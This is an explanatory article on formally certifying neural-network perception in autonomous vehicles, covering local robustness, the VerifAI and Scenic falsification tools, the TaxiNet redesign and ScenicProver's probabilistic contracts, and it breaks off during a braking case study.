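# Formal certification of neural perception in autonomous vehicles

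## What it means to certify a driving system's perception

Many autonomous vehicles rely on neural networks to classify traffic signs, find other road users and estimate distances from camera images. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical parameters, often millions of them, fitted to example data. Formal certification of perception is the attempt to prove mathematically that such a network, or the vehicle that depends on it, behaves acceptably across a whole set of situations, including ones nobody has tried. A certificate here means a proof, or a claim made with a stated level of confidence, that a property holds across that set, not a regulator's approval.

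The work belongs to formal methods, the field of computer science concerned with mathematical specification and proof. Chip designers already use these methods routinely. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2020) describes the usual setup, in which a verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property. The verifier determines whether the system has the property in that environment. If it does not, the verifier usually produces a counterexample, an execution in which the property fails. All three inputs are hard to write down for a driving system.

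### From camera to movement and back

Take a single image. In an emergency-braking example that Seshia and colleagues use, the camera delivers 1000 by 600 pixels with three colour values each, so 1.8 million numbers. The perception network reduces these to something short, such as the label "stop sign" or the distance to an obstacle. The controller receives only this short output and computes steering, throttle and brake commands from it. The car moves, the next image is therefore different, and the cycle starts again. Engineers call this cycle the closed loop. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, write it in one line:

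$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t,\; g(h(x_t, e)))$$

Here $x_t$ is the state of the vehicle at step $t$ (position, speed, heading, distance from the lane centre), $h$ is the camera and the network taken together, $g$ is the controller and $f$ is the physics of the vehicle. The letter $e$ stands for conditions such as light, fog and rain, which are easy to overlook but matter a good deal. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports that TaxiNet, a Boeing network that helps a taxiing aircraft stay near the runway's centreline, performs very differently in bright and dark conditions.

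Perception networks differ in what they output. A traffic-sign classifier produces a score for each type of sign, and its answer is the type with the highest score. A pose estimator produces the three-dimensional position and orientation of an object, such as the vehicle ahead, relative to the camera, using three numbers for each. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2024) studies a pose estimator for parked aeroplanes, in which a network locates 23 predefined points on the aircraft and a geometric calculation turns them into a pose.

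### Why nobody can specify "this image shows a stop sign"

A physical stop sign has an exact specification that an inspector can check by eye and with a tape measure. The US Federal Highway Administration's (FHWA) *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), the national manual on traffic signs, sets the minimum size at 30 by 30 inches on ordinary single-lane roads and 36 by 36 on multi-lane ones, and forbids any secondary text on the sign's face. An earlier FHWA figure, *STOP and YIELD Signs and Plaques* (2009), shows a red octagon with a white border and the word STOP in white.

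Images of the sign have no such specification. The same octagon may fill half the frame or cover a few dozen pixels. At dusk its red may be nearly black, and a branch may hide two of the letters. Someone would also have to decide whether a stop sign counts if it is printed on a van or reflected in a shop window. A complete definition would have to sort $256^{1{,}800{,}000}$ possible images into those that show a stop sign and those that don't. Seshia and colleagues call the similar task of defining each type of road user "extremely difficult, if not impossible".

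Engineers use machine learning for perception precisely because they have no succinct statement of the right input-output relation, as *Certified Control* (2021) points out. More careful engineering would not supply one. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) counts it as a virtue of neural networks that they suit problems people cannot specify in detail, since the training data convey the intended behaviour implicitly. The pose estimator is a little easier to specify because the true pose is a physical quantity that other instruments can measure, but nobody can write down the rule that leads from every possible image to the pose.

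One of two ways round the problem is to specify the behaviour of the whole vehicle first, as Seshia and colleagues recommend. Such a requirement, for example that the vehicle keeps a minimum distance from every object, does not mention pixels. In the lane-keeping example of Miao and colleagues, a state is unsafe when $|d_L| \ge L/2$, where $d_L$ is the car's distance from the lane centre and $L$ is the lane width. One then uses the vehicle-level requirement to derive limits on the network errors that the controller can tolerate, and these limits serve as a partial specification of perception.

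The alternative is to start from one image that a person has already labeled correctly and require the output to stay acceptable for every sufficiently similar image. This property, called local robustness, can be specified with one label and a set of altered images that deserve the same label, without a general definition of a stop sign.

### Local robustness, exactly

The set of altered images is the perturbation set. The most common choice is an $L_p$ ball, which contains every image within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original image $x_0$. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, give the standard formulas:

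$$\mathcal{B}(x_0) = \{x : \|x - x_0\|_p \le \varepsilon\}, \qquad \|v\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |v_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad \|v\|_\infty = \max_i |v_i|$$

With $p = 2$ this is the Euclidean distance over all the pixel values, and with $p = \infty$ it is the largest change to any single pixel value.

The choice of norm determines which images count as near the original. Take a 1000 by 600 colour image with pixel values from 0 to 255. Adding 2 to every colour value brightens the image slightly and gives an $L_\infty$ distance of 2 and an $L_2$ distance of about 2,683. A speck of dirt that changes a 5 by 5 pixel patch by 200 in every colour gives an $L_\infty$ distance of 200, which is a hundred times larger, but an $L_2$ distance of about 1,732, which is smaller. A certificate for a ball in one norm may therefore offer little assurance against a disturbance that a ball in another norm would include.

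For the classifier, let $y_j(x)$ be the score of sign type $j$ for image $x$, and let $i^*$ be the correct type. The classifier is locally robust on a perturbation set $\mathcal{X}$ if

$$y_{i^*}(x) > y_j(x) \quad \text{for all } x \in \mathcal{X} \text{ and all } j \ne i^*.$$

In other words, the smallest margin between the correct score and its nearest rival, taken over the entire set, is above zero.

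A pose estimator cannot meet a condition this strict, because its outputs are continuous and almost any change to the image will move them slightly. Its definition needs a tolerance. Luo and colleagues require, for every image $x$ in $\mathcal{X}$,

$$|r(\hat R(x)) - r(R)| \le \varepsilon_r, \qquad |\hat t(x) - t| \le \varepsilon_t,$$

where $R$ and $t$ are the reference rotation and position, $\hat R(x)$ and $\hat t(x)$ are the estimates from the altered image, and $r$ converts a rotation into three angles. The inequalities hold axis by axis, so the engineer chooses six limits, for instance one metre for each direction of position. Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, state a similar condition for the image points from which a pose follows, and limit the errors of all the points jointly.

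Under both definitions, $\mathcal{X}$ can be a set other than a ball. Luo and colleagues argue that small $L_p$ balls describe real disturbances badly because they let every pixel vary independently, whereas a change of light or weather alters many pixels together. They instead use a convex hull of images, which is the set of all weighted averages of the original and a chosen set of altered versions.

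Whatever its shape, the set must contain only images that share the same correct answer. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) note in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that a very small set gives little information about real robustness, while a very large one may include images that a classifier should label differently. This second problem arises more readily with poses, because when an object shifts within the image, its true pose has usually changed too, and the old reference no longer applies.

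### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property.

Suppose that the smallest margin between "stop sign" and its nearest rival, over some ball, is 0.4. The verifier computes a lower bound on this margin, typically by propagating the whole set of images through the network layer by layer. If the bound is 0.1, the classifier is provably robust on that ball. If the bound is −0.3, the verifier has failed to prove something true and should return "unknown". Such a verifier is sound but incomplete. Luo and Liu's verifier behaves in this way. It searches for violations in a set of outputs somewhat larger than the set the network can actually produce. Finding none proves that there are none, but a violation it finds may be an output that no actual image produces.

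Verifying a neural network is NP-hard, and the complete methods that Meng and colleagues survey can take time exponential in the size of the network, so the designers of recent tools commonly give up completeness to keep soundness and speed. Soundness is also qualified, because most proofs treat the network's arithmetic as exact even though computers round. Meng and colleagues found that only a few of 39 surveyed works account for this rounding.

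### Four kinds of result

Research on driving perception produces four kinds of result, and they license quite different statements.

Falsification is a guided search for a counterexample, a scenario in which the system violates its specification. The toolkit VerifAI, for example, runs such searches in simulated driving. If the search finds a counterexample, the engineer can say that the system fails in that scenario and replay the failure, at least in the simulator. If it finds none, the system is still not guaranteed to meet the specification. *Part-X*, a paper on search-based testing, describes this lack of a guarantee as a major limitation that keeps falsification out of certification procedures.

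Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, define the failure probability as the chance that a disturbance, drawn from a stated probability model, makes the system violate its specification. If 1,000 independent runs drawn from that model all pass, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 0.3% per run, though a rate of 0.3% would still be terrible for a car. The bound holds only for the modelled traffic and weather, so it does not apply where real fog is thicker or more common than in the model.

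**Proofs about a single image.** This kind of proof shows that no change to a given image within the perturbation set moves the output outside its limits. A deterministic proof covers the whole set, and its guarantee is not probabilistic, but it applies only to that image and its perturbations. *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems* (2018) distinguishes this from robustness over whole classes of images, which it leaves to future work. Researchers often report a verified rate, the share of eligible test images for which the verifier succeeds. This is a useful measure of a network, but a rate of 90% on test images does not prove anything about the next image the camera takes.

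**A proof about all trajectories.** Miao and colleagues call the closed loop safe if, for every starting state in a set $X_0$ and every environment in a set $E'$, the vehicle never enters an unsafe state. This permits by far the strongest statement of the four, such as that the car stays in its lane from any of these starting states in any of these environments. However, the proof is about models of the vehicle, the camera and the network, and the model of perception is generally the weakest. In earlier lane-keeping work that Miao and colleagues describe, researchers proved that the car stays safe if the network's errors stay within stated limits, but they could check only against data whether the errors do so.

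Such a premise can fail. Miao and colleagues used error limits learned from data to correct a network's estimates in 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios that had ended in safety violations. The correction kept 33 of the scenarios safe. Miao and colleagues suggest that in the other 12, the learned limits did not fully match the network's behaviour.

### A wrong answer that is stable, and harmless

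Either a proof about one image or a proof about the vehicle can hold without the other. Suppose a car approaches a muddy stop sign at 30 mph. In the frame taken at 40 metres, the classifier labels the sign "yield" by a wide margin, and a verifier proves that no image in the surrounding ball changes that label. The label is wrong, but the classifier still satisfies Meng and colleagues' definition of robustness, which requires only that the output stay the same within the ball. It fails the definition given earlier, which requires the correct label, but only because a person looked at the image and supplied that label.

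The car then drives on. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives a braking distance of around 15 metres at this speed, so the car can travel another 25 metres before it must brake. That takes nearly two seconds, or about 18 frames at ten frames a second. If the classifier gets enough of those frames right, the tracking software, which combines detections over time, registers the sign and the car stops as usual.

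Wang and colleagues recorded how often object detectors missed deliberately altered stop signs at various distances, then applied those miss rates in closed-loop simulation at 25, 30 and 35 mph. The most effective alteration caused misses in 71.2% of cases overall, yet the simulated car never overran the stop line, because the tracker always picked up the sign while the car still had room to brake. They made only ten runs at each speed, however, and ten runs without a violation show, with 95% confidence, only that the violation rate is below about 26%. When they designed the alterations with the whole vehicle in mind, the violation rate rose by around 70%.

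Some misclassifications are much more likely than others to cause a failure of the whole system, so *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) judges perception by system-level requirements. Which misclassifications these are depends on speed, tracking and braking distance, none of which is part of the definition of local robustness. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) cites a fatal crash in which the software classified a pedestrian first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and its prediction of the pedestrian's path also varied.

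## VerifAI: searching simulated driving for failures

One way to find the perception errors that cause crashes is to simulate the whole vehicle and search for scenes in which it fails. VerifAI, an open-source toolkit from the University of California, Berkeley, runs such searches. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) introduced its approach as simulation guided by formal models and specifications. Its developers still maintain the toolkit. PyPI, the public index of Python packages, lists a VerifAI release from 8 May 2026 and a release of Scenic, its companion language, from 7 May.

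### From a scene description to an error table

The user connects a simulator to VerifAI, then provides a system that can run in it (the perception network, the controller and the vehicle's dynamics), a description of the environment, and a property that the closed loop should satisfy. VerifAI treats the simulator as a black box, sending settings in and getting trajectories back, so it needs no access to the simulator's equations.

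The environment description is usually a program in Scenic, a probabilistic programming language that lets an engineer define a distribution of scenes in a few lines (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Scenic*). One program re-creates a 2017 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which stopped traffic hid a turning car from an autonomous one. One line places the autonomous car anywhere along the middle of its lane. Another puts a second stopped car 5 to 8 m behind the one that blocks the view, shifted by up to half a metre to either side. Each draw from the program gives one concrete scene. According to the Scenic documentation, programs can also define how agents react as the scene unfolds. Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues (2023) extended the language to three-dimensional environments in *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0*.

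In each iteration of a search, a sampler chooses values for the scene's features, and the simulator builds the scene and runs the closed loop on rendered camera images. A monitor then scores the trajectory against the property. If the trajectory violates the property, VerifAI adds a row to an error table, which has one column for each scene feature. Some samplers use the score to choose the next scene.

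The features include the positions and colours of cars, the amount of rain and the time of day. A search over pixels would have to cover every possible image, nearly all of them noise that no road produces. Scene features also keep the images consistent with one another as the car moves, and the correct answer is already available because the simulator sets the cones' positions. An engineer can understand and photograph "an orange car behind the cones", but can hardly do either with a list of altered pixel values. However, the search covers only the features somebody thought to list.

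### Scoring a run

A yes-or-no verdict gives a search little to go on, since a car that clears an obstacle by 5 cm passes just as well as one that clears it by 5 m. VerifAI therefore computes a number from a formula in metric temporal logic, a formal language for requirements that extend over time. Its operators include $G$ ("always") and $F$ ("eventually"), either of which can carry a time interval $I$. The usual name for the number is robustness, but it has nothing to do with the local robustness of a network, so "score" is clearer here. For a formula $\varphi$ at time $t$ the score $\rho$ follows these rules:

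$$\rho(\mu \ge 0,\, t) = \mu(t), \qquad \rho(\neg\varphi,\, t) = -\rho(\varphi,\, t), \qquad \rho(\varphi \wedge \psi,\, t) = \min\big(\rho(\varphi,t),\, \rho(\psi,t)\big)$$

$$\rho(G_I\,\varphi,\, t) = \min_{t' \in t+I} \rho(\varphi,\, t'), \qquad \rho(F_I\,\varphi,\, t) = \max_{t' \in t+I} \rho(\varphi,\, t')$$

Here $\mu$ is any measurable quantity, defined so that it is non-negative when the condition holds. A run satisfies the formula if its score is positive and violates it if the score is negative, with zero as the boundary.

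Take the property "always stay at least 2 m from the cones". If $d(t)$ is the distance to the nearest cone, the condition at each moment is $d(t) - 2 \ge 0$, and the score of the run is the smallest value of $d(t) - 2$. Suppose the simulator records distances of 9.0, 6.2, 3.8, 2.4, 3.1 and 5.5 m. Subtracting 2 gives 7.0, 4.2, 1.8, 0.4, 1.1 and 3.5, so the score is 0.4 and the car had 40 cm to spare. In another run the network notices the cones later, and the distances are 9.0, 6.0, 3.2, 1.7, 1.3 and 4.8 m. The score is now $1.3 - 2 = -0.7$, a violation by 70 cm at the worst moment. (The score covers only the recorded moments, so a coarse time step can miss the closest approach.)

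The minimum does not reflect how long a violation lasts. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with 19 formalised driving rules, shows that the choice of how to score violations affects which trajectory counts as better. Its default score for keeping clear of other vehicles uses the worst violation, but it also offers a sum over the trajectory, which penalises a car that keeps coming slightly too close. For staying on the road, the area of the car outside the boundary stops growing once the whole car is off the road, so the benchmark adds a distance term to distinguish small excursions from large ones.

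### Choosing the next scene

Passive samplers do not use the scores. The simplest draws scenes at random, which tends to leave clumps and gaps. A Halton sequence fills the space more evenly. Its $i$-th value comes from writing $i$ in a prime base, reversing the digits and putting "0." in front of them. In base 2, the numbers 1 to 5 become 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8 and 5/8. Scaled to times between 6 am and 6 pm, these are noon, 9 am, 3 pm, 7:30 am and 1:30 pm, so each new time falls in a gap between earlier ones or at the edges of the range. Each additional feature uses a different prime.

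Active samplers use the results of earlier runs to choose the next one. VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler divides the range of each feature into equal buckets and shifts probability towards buckets where runs failed. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model that predicts the score of untried scenes, then tries one where the predicted score is low or the prediction is very uncertain. This extra computation makes sense when a single simulation takes a minute or more.

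Active samplers find more failures, but often the same failure again and again. Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, added a compromise that borrows from the problem of a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts. For each bucket $j$ of a feature, their sampler computes

$$Q_j = \hat\mu_j + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{T_j}}$$

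and picks the bucket with the largest value. Here $\hat\mu_j$ is the observed rate of counterexamples, $T_j$ is how often the sampler has tried the bucket and $t$ is the number of runs so far. After 100 runs, a bucket with 50 tries and a 40% failure rate has $Q \approx 0.83$, while one with 5 tries and no failures has $Q \approx 1.36$, so the sampler goes to the neglected bucket. In driving scenarios in the CARLA simulator, this method found more counterexamples than Halton sampling and only slightly fewer than cross-entropy, and its samples were more varied than those of cross-entropy.

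The same work runs several simulations at once. Across seven scenarios, using five processes multiplied the number of simulations completed in 30 minutes by 2.7 to 5.0. The gain can fall short of five partly because scenes are still chosen one at a time, as Indaheng, Kim and colleagues (2021) noted in *A Scenario-Based Platform for Testing Autonomous Vehicle Behavior Prediction Models in Simulation*, where they measured a speedup of about 3.1. They used VerifAI to test a network that predicts other cars' paths, and between 2.5% and 51% of runs were counterexamples, depending on the scenario. The two highest rates came from scenarios with an oncoming car turning left across an intersection.

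A vehicle must meet many requirements, and joining them with "and" gives the smallest of their scores, even when one is in metres and another in seconds. Viswanadha and colleagues instead let the user rank the requirements in a rulebook, a graph whose arrows run from more important rules to less important ones. They tested this at a four-way intersection with five rules, each requiring the tested car to stay at least 5 m from one of five other cars. With a ranking, the search found scenes that broke four rules at once, compared with three without a ranking. When the search ran in parallel, these numbers rose to five and four. When they merged the rules into one objective that counted a run as a failure only if it broke all five, the cross-entropy sampler found no failures, probably because the objective gave no credit for breaking only four.

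Chang and colleagues use a related measure in which the penalty for breaking a rule is $2^m$, where $m$ is the number of rules ranked below it. In a strict ranking, breaking one rule therefore always carries a larger penalty than the total for breaking all the lower ones.

A search that finds no failure still proves nothing about the scenes it did not try, and those are nearly all of them: six features with ten settings each already make a million combinations, of which 4,000 runs cover at most 0.4%. Active sampling also gives up the statistical claim that random runs would support, since it deliberately favours scenes that are likely to fail, and Viswanadha and colleagues computed confidence intervals only for Halton runs, which they treated as an approximation to random ones. (The framework in *ScenicProver* (2025) combines evidence from tests with proofs.)

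A counterexample is useful however the search found it, because it gives engineers something to repair and helps them decide which scenes are worth expensive time on a test track. There is now some evidence on both uses.

### The orange car behind the cones

In the best-known VerifAI experiment, Dreossi and colleagues simulated a car that must pass a disabled vehicle and traffic cones blocking the road. A conventional line detector keeps the car in its lane while a neural network estimates the distance to the cones. When the estimate falls below 15 m, the car changes lanes. The property being tested required the car to keep a minimum distance from the cones and not overshoot during the lane change. The search could vary the positions and orientations of all objects, the disabled car's colour, and the tested car's cruising speed and reaction time.

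Active samplers, guided by the score, found that the network fails to detect the cones when the disabled car behind them is orange. In the counterexample Dreossi and colleagues show, the tested car starts its lane change too late and hits the disabled car. They give no run counts, so the experiment shows that the failure exists but not how common it is. Finding it also depended on someone having made the disabled car's colour a variable, since no number of runs with a white car would have exposed the failure.

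Other tools try to reduce this dependence on what the engineer thinks of. *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework* (Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta, 2025) generates scenarios from a symbolic model of traffic to cover chosen combinations of manoeuvres by surrounding cars. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) uses a language model to help turn police crash reports into Scenic programs, then draws 2,000 random variants of each crash. Both widen the set of scenes, but colour can vary only if the symbolic model includes it, and crash reports cover only crashes that have already happened.

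### Searching only where perception matters

Many perception errors make no difference to the vehicle, so testing the network on every scene wastes effort. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, divide the search to avoid this. They first replace the network with an imaginary one that is always right and determine which starting conditions are safe. They then do the same with a network that is always wrong. If $U^+_\varphi$ and $U^-_\varphi$ are the starting conditions that satisfy the property in these two cases, the network's answers can matter only in the region of uncertainty

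$$U_{rou} = U^+_\varphi \setminus U^-_\varphi.$$

Outside this region, the vehicle either fails even with perfect perception or succeeds even with perception that is always wrong. Inside it, a separate analyser looks for images that the real network gets wrong, and the full closed loop is then run on those cases to test whether a collision follows.

The example is an emergency-braking system with starting speeds up to 40 mph and an obstacle up to 60 m ahead. Radar covers the nearest 30 m, and beyond that the system relies on a camera and an image classifier. The analyser sampled 1,000 pictures, varying the position of the car ahead, its distance and the brightness of the picture. In these pictures, AlexNet, an early image classifier, tended to miss cars that were in the middle of the road rather than in one of the lanes.

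With such a picture, the closed loop scored −24.6 when the car started at 25 mph from 40 m, which meant a collision. Another collision, from 27 mph and 45 m, no longer occurred when the researchers moved the car ahead to the side of the picture, and the score rose from −23.9 to 9.1. Other candidates were harmless. For example, the car stopped in time when it started at 28 mph from 50 m. A second classifier, Inception-v3, made an isolated error on a car less than 5 m away, but this could not affect the outcome because the system uses radar at that range.

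The paper suggests that the same division could support a proof if a verifier could handle the two imaginary networks and some method could cover the whole region of uncertainty. It does not attempt such a proof.

### Retraining on the failures

The obvious fix is to add the failures to the training data. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues tried this in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (2018) with squeezeDet, a car-detection network, using synthetic pictures made by pasting 36 car models onto 35 road backgrounds. On ordinary test pictures, squeezeDet's precision (the share of reported cars that were real) and recall (the share of real cars it reported) were both about 98%. On counterexamples from a random search, they were 62% and 74%.

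Retraining with 750 added counterexamples raised precision on held-out counterexamples by 14 to 16 percentage points on average, depending on the sampler. The standard practice of adding cropped, flipped and blurred copies of images raised it by about 5 points. Recall rose by 14 to 15 points with counterexamples from the random and Halton samplers, but by only 6 with those from the cross-entropy sampler. This is consistent with the concern that an active sampler such as cross-entropy produces many examples of the same mistake.

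The error table can help explain failures and find more of them. Among 500 counterexamples, 13 showed a white car from behind on a forest road, with the other cars facing the camera. The researchers concluded that the network misses white cars driving away on forest roads, though 13 cases seem few for that conclusion. The table was more clearly useful for guiding the search. In 10,000 tries, sampling around its recurring patterns produced 329 counterexamples, compared with 103 for random sampling. Halton sampling, which uses no feedback, produced 287.

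Counterexamples also took longer to find with each round of retraining. The first round took about 6 hours, the second 14 and the third 26, and the researchers abandoned a fourth after more than 50. They call this an informal measure of growing assurance, which seems fair, though it applies only to one sampler and one set of pasted pictures.

Better detection does not always prevent a crash. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (2018) describes two braking networks retrained on misclassified images. Both reached about 92% accuracy on validation images, but in the closed loop the car still hit an awkwardly placed obstacle with either network. The impacts were slower because the system detected the obstacle earlier.

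### Redesigning the taxiing network

The fullest account of a repair concerns TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental taxiing system. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested it in the flight simulator X-Plane. Boeing supplied the network without describing its training images, so the Berkeley team could not guess in advance where the gaps were. (Other researchers have sought closed-loop proofs for the same system.)

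The aircraft started up to 8 m from the centreline and up to 30° off course, under varying clouds, rain and daylight. It had to come within 1.5 m of the centreline within 10 seconds and stay there until the 30-second run ended. The formula for this requirement is $F_{[0,10]}\,G(|e| \le 1.5)$, where $e$ is the distance from the centreline. TaxiNet met the requirement in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 random runs, and the aircraft left the runway completely in 9.1% of them.

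The error table helped to explain why. Performance was poor in the early morning, and around 1,350 to 1,500 m along the runway the aircraft veered off completely, because another runway crosses there and interrupts the markings. Results also fluctuated on clear afternoons, although the images were bright. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it. When they re-ran the same afternoons with shadows switched off in the simulator, the fluctuations vanished. They also re-ran failed cases using the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. Every case they re-ran this way passed, so the fault lay in perception and not in the steering controller.

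They then trained new versions on fresh images, keeping the training set the same size.

| Training images | Runs meeting the requirement | Runs leaving the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original Boeing set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes from the Scenic program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton scenes from the same program | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra scenes near the crossing and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from adding general variety to the data, before anyone targeted a particular failure. The targeted data helped near the crossing, but the aircraft still typically strayed several metres there, and performance on the rest of the runway got worse.

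Adding counterexamples to the existing training data had worked for squeezeDet but did not help here. The researchers enlarged the 82% version's training set by 20%. It reached 85% with more generic scenes, stayed at 82% with failures found by the cross-entropy sampler, and fell to 73% with pictures of the crossing. In this study, counterexamples were valuable for diagnosis but no better than ordinary scenes as training data, and sometimes worse. Fremont and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate is not good enough for a safety-critical system, and they describe TaxiNet as a prototype that nobody intended to deploy.

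### From the simulator to the track

Track tests use real vehicles but are slow. At GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California, eight people needed half a day to set up one scenario and another half day for about 25 runs. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) examined whether VerifAI could pick the runs worth doing.

They built a detailed digital copy of part of the site and simulated a car running Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system whose networks detect obstacles from laser-scanner data. The car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. The Scenic program varied the delay before the pedestrian sets off (7 to 15 seconds), the distance walked before hesitating (4 to 7 m) and the duration of the hesitation (1 to 3 seconds). The property required the centres of the car and pedestrian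 to stay more than 2.5 m apart.

Of 1,294 simulated cases, 2% violated the property. The researchers used plots of the scores to choose seven cases to test on the track: two that had failed, three that had passed but lay close to failures, and two that had passed with only safe cases around them. They then carried out 23 runs with a real car and a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform.

The main result is that 62.5% of unsafe simulated cases were unsafe on the track and 93.3% of safe ones were safe, though these are percentages of runs, not cases. The two failing cases produced 8 runs, of which 5 violated the property and one ended in a collision with the dummy. The five passing cases produced 15 runs, of which 14 were safe. With so few runs, the percentages are very rough. Even if all runs were independent, the 95% intervals would be about 24% to 91% for the first and about 68% to nearly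 100% for the second. The difference between the groups is harder to dismiss, since chance alone would put five or more of the six unsafe runs in the failing group less than 1% of the time. But that calculation also assumes independent runs, and repeated runs of two scenarios are not quite independent.

The exception was a near miss. In simulation, the car and pedestrian had stayed at least 5.85 m apart in that case, but in one run on the track the distance fell to 1.94 m. All five runs of the two robustly safe cases passed, though one came within 29 cm of the limit.

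From replays of the six unsafe runs, Fremont and colleagues attributed four to planning, in which Apollo switched back and forth between yielding and overtaking, and one to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path. They attributed the sixth, which was the collision, to perception, because Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. Certifying the perception network alone would not have addressed the other five.

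The researchers also measured the gap between simulation and track. For four track runs with good position data, they fed the timings achieved on the track back into the simulator and ran each case five times. They compared the trajectories using the Skorokhod metric, which measures the worst deviation between two paths in space or time. A shift of 1 m at one point and a delay of 1 second throughout both count as 1. A small enough bound on this distance would allow a temporal-logic guarantee to carry over from the simulator to the real car. The measured distances between track and simulation were about 5 to 11, far too large to carry over a guarantee about a 2.5 m margin. Even repeated simulations of the same case differed from one another by 1.1 to 3.7 on average. The simulator was deterministic, so this variation came from Apollo or from its connection to the simulator.

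## Combining proofs and simulation tests into one safety guarantee

A guided search can show that a vehicle fails, but not how often. Estimating a failure rate takes independent runs, each drawn at random from a stated distribution of scenes. Suppose the vehicle passes any one run with probability $p$. It then passes all of $n$ runs with probability $p^n$. If $p^n$ is less than some small number $\alpha$, an unbroken series of passes would be a very unlikely accident, so at confidence $1-\alpha$ one can rule out every such $p$. This leaves

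$$p \ge \alpha^{1/n}.$$

Showing a 99.9% success rate at 99.9% confidence requires $n \ge \ln 0.001 / \ln 0.999 \approx 6904.3$, or 6,905 runs without a failure. Showing a 99.99% success rate at the same confidence requires 69,075. The number of runs depends less on the confidence level, and the 99.9% claim still requires 2,995 runs at 95% confidence.

If $k$ of the $n$ runs pass and the rest fail, the usual tool is the Clopper–Pearson bound. It is the value of $p$ at which $k$ or more passes would have probability exactly $\alpha$:

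$$\sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = \alpha.$$

With $k = n$ this reduces to the first formula. The tester should also fix the number of runs in advance, since stopping as soon as the record looks good will overstate the result.

The guarantee covers only the modelled weather and traffic, which can matter a lot. If 0.1% of the sampled scenes are foggy, a car that fails in all of them can still meet the 99.9% claim. In a city where 5% of scenes are foggy, the same car would succeed only 95% of the time.

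### Contracts between components

These runs also apply to only one version of the car, so engineers have to repeat them all if they retrain the camera network. Splitting the system into components helps, because a change to one component leaves the evidence about the others intact.

The usual way to split a system is with assume-guarantee contracts. A contract is a pair $(A, G)$, where $A$ is what a component assumes about its surroundings and $G$ is what it guarantees in return. A run satisfies the contract if $G$ holds whenever $A$ does. A run in which $A$ is false therefore satisfies the contract automatically, so a contract with a rarely true assumption promises very little. (Other researchers have learned contracts for perception networks from data.)

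*ScenicProver* presents a tool that combines such contracts. The user describes the scenes in Scenic, divides the system into components, writes a contract for each and chooses the evidence for it. The first option is a proof in Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. A contract with a valid proof counts as holding with probability 1. The second is simulation, which gives a Clopper–Pearson bound. The third is to assume that the contract holds with a stated probability, for example because a supplier has specified it.

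Rules then combine these probabilities into a bound for the whole system. If two components satisfy their contracts with probabilities of at least $p_1$ and $p_2$, both do so with probability at least $p_1 + p_2 - 1$. This covers the worst case, in which their failures never coincide. For example, bounds of 99% and 98% give 97%. The confidence levels multiply, which requires the two pieces of evidence to be independent. A refinement step then shows that the combined contract implies the user's requirement, so the same bound applies to that requirement. The tool Pacti computes many of these combinations automatically, and the user supplies a Lean proof where Pacti cannot establish a refinement.

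The new rule in the paper is the weak merge, which joins two contracts that cover different conditions for the same component. If the first assumes $A_1$, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the bounds inside and outside those conditions, the total is

$$p_1 \cdot P(A_1) + p_2 \cdot (1 - P(A_1)).$$

Suppose a proof covers 35% of scenes and tests show at least 95% success on the rest. The overall success rate is then at least $0.35 + 0.65 \times 0.95 = 96.75\%$. In practice, the exact probability $P(A_1)$ that a scene meets the proof's conditions $A_1$ may be unknown, so ScenicProver draws scenes at random and counts each one that meets $A_1$ as a pass without simulating it. This saves time only if the tool can check those conditions at the start of a run, as it can with the weather or the width of the car ahead.

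### Emergency braking with three distance sensors

The first case study is a simplified emergency-braking system that must stay more than 5 m behind the car ahead. Both cars travel at no more than 5.4 m/s, or about 12 mph. A radar, a laser sensor and a camera each estimate the distance, and the perception system outputs the median of the three. The perception system's contract requires this output to be within 0.1 m of the true distance whenever a car is in front. A safety filter in the control system brakes fully if the estimate is too small, and full braking must reduce the speed by a fixed amount at each step.

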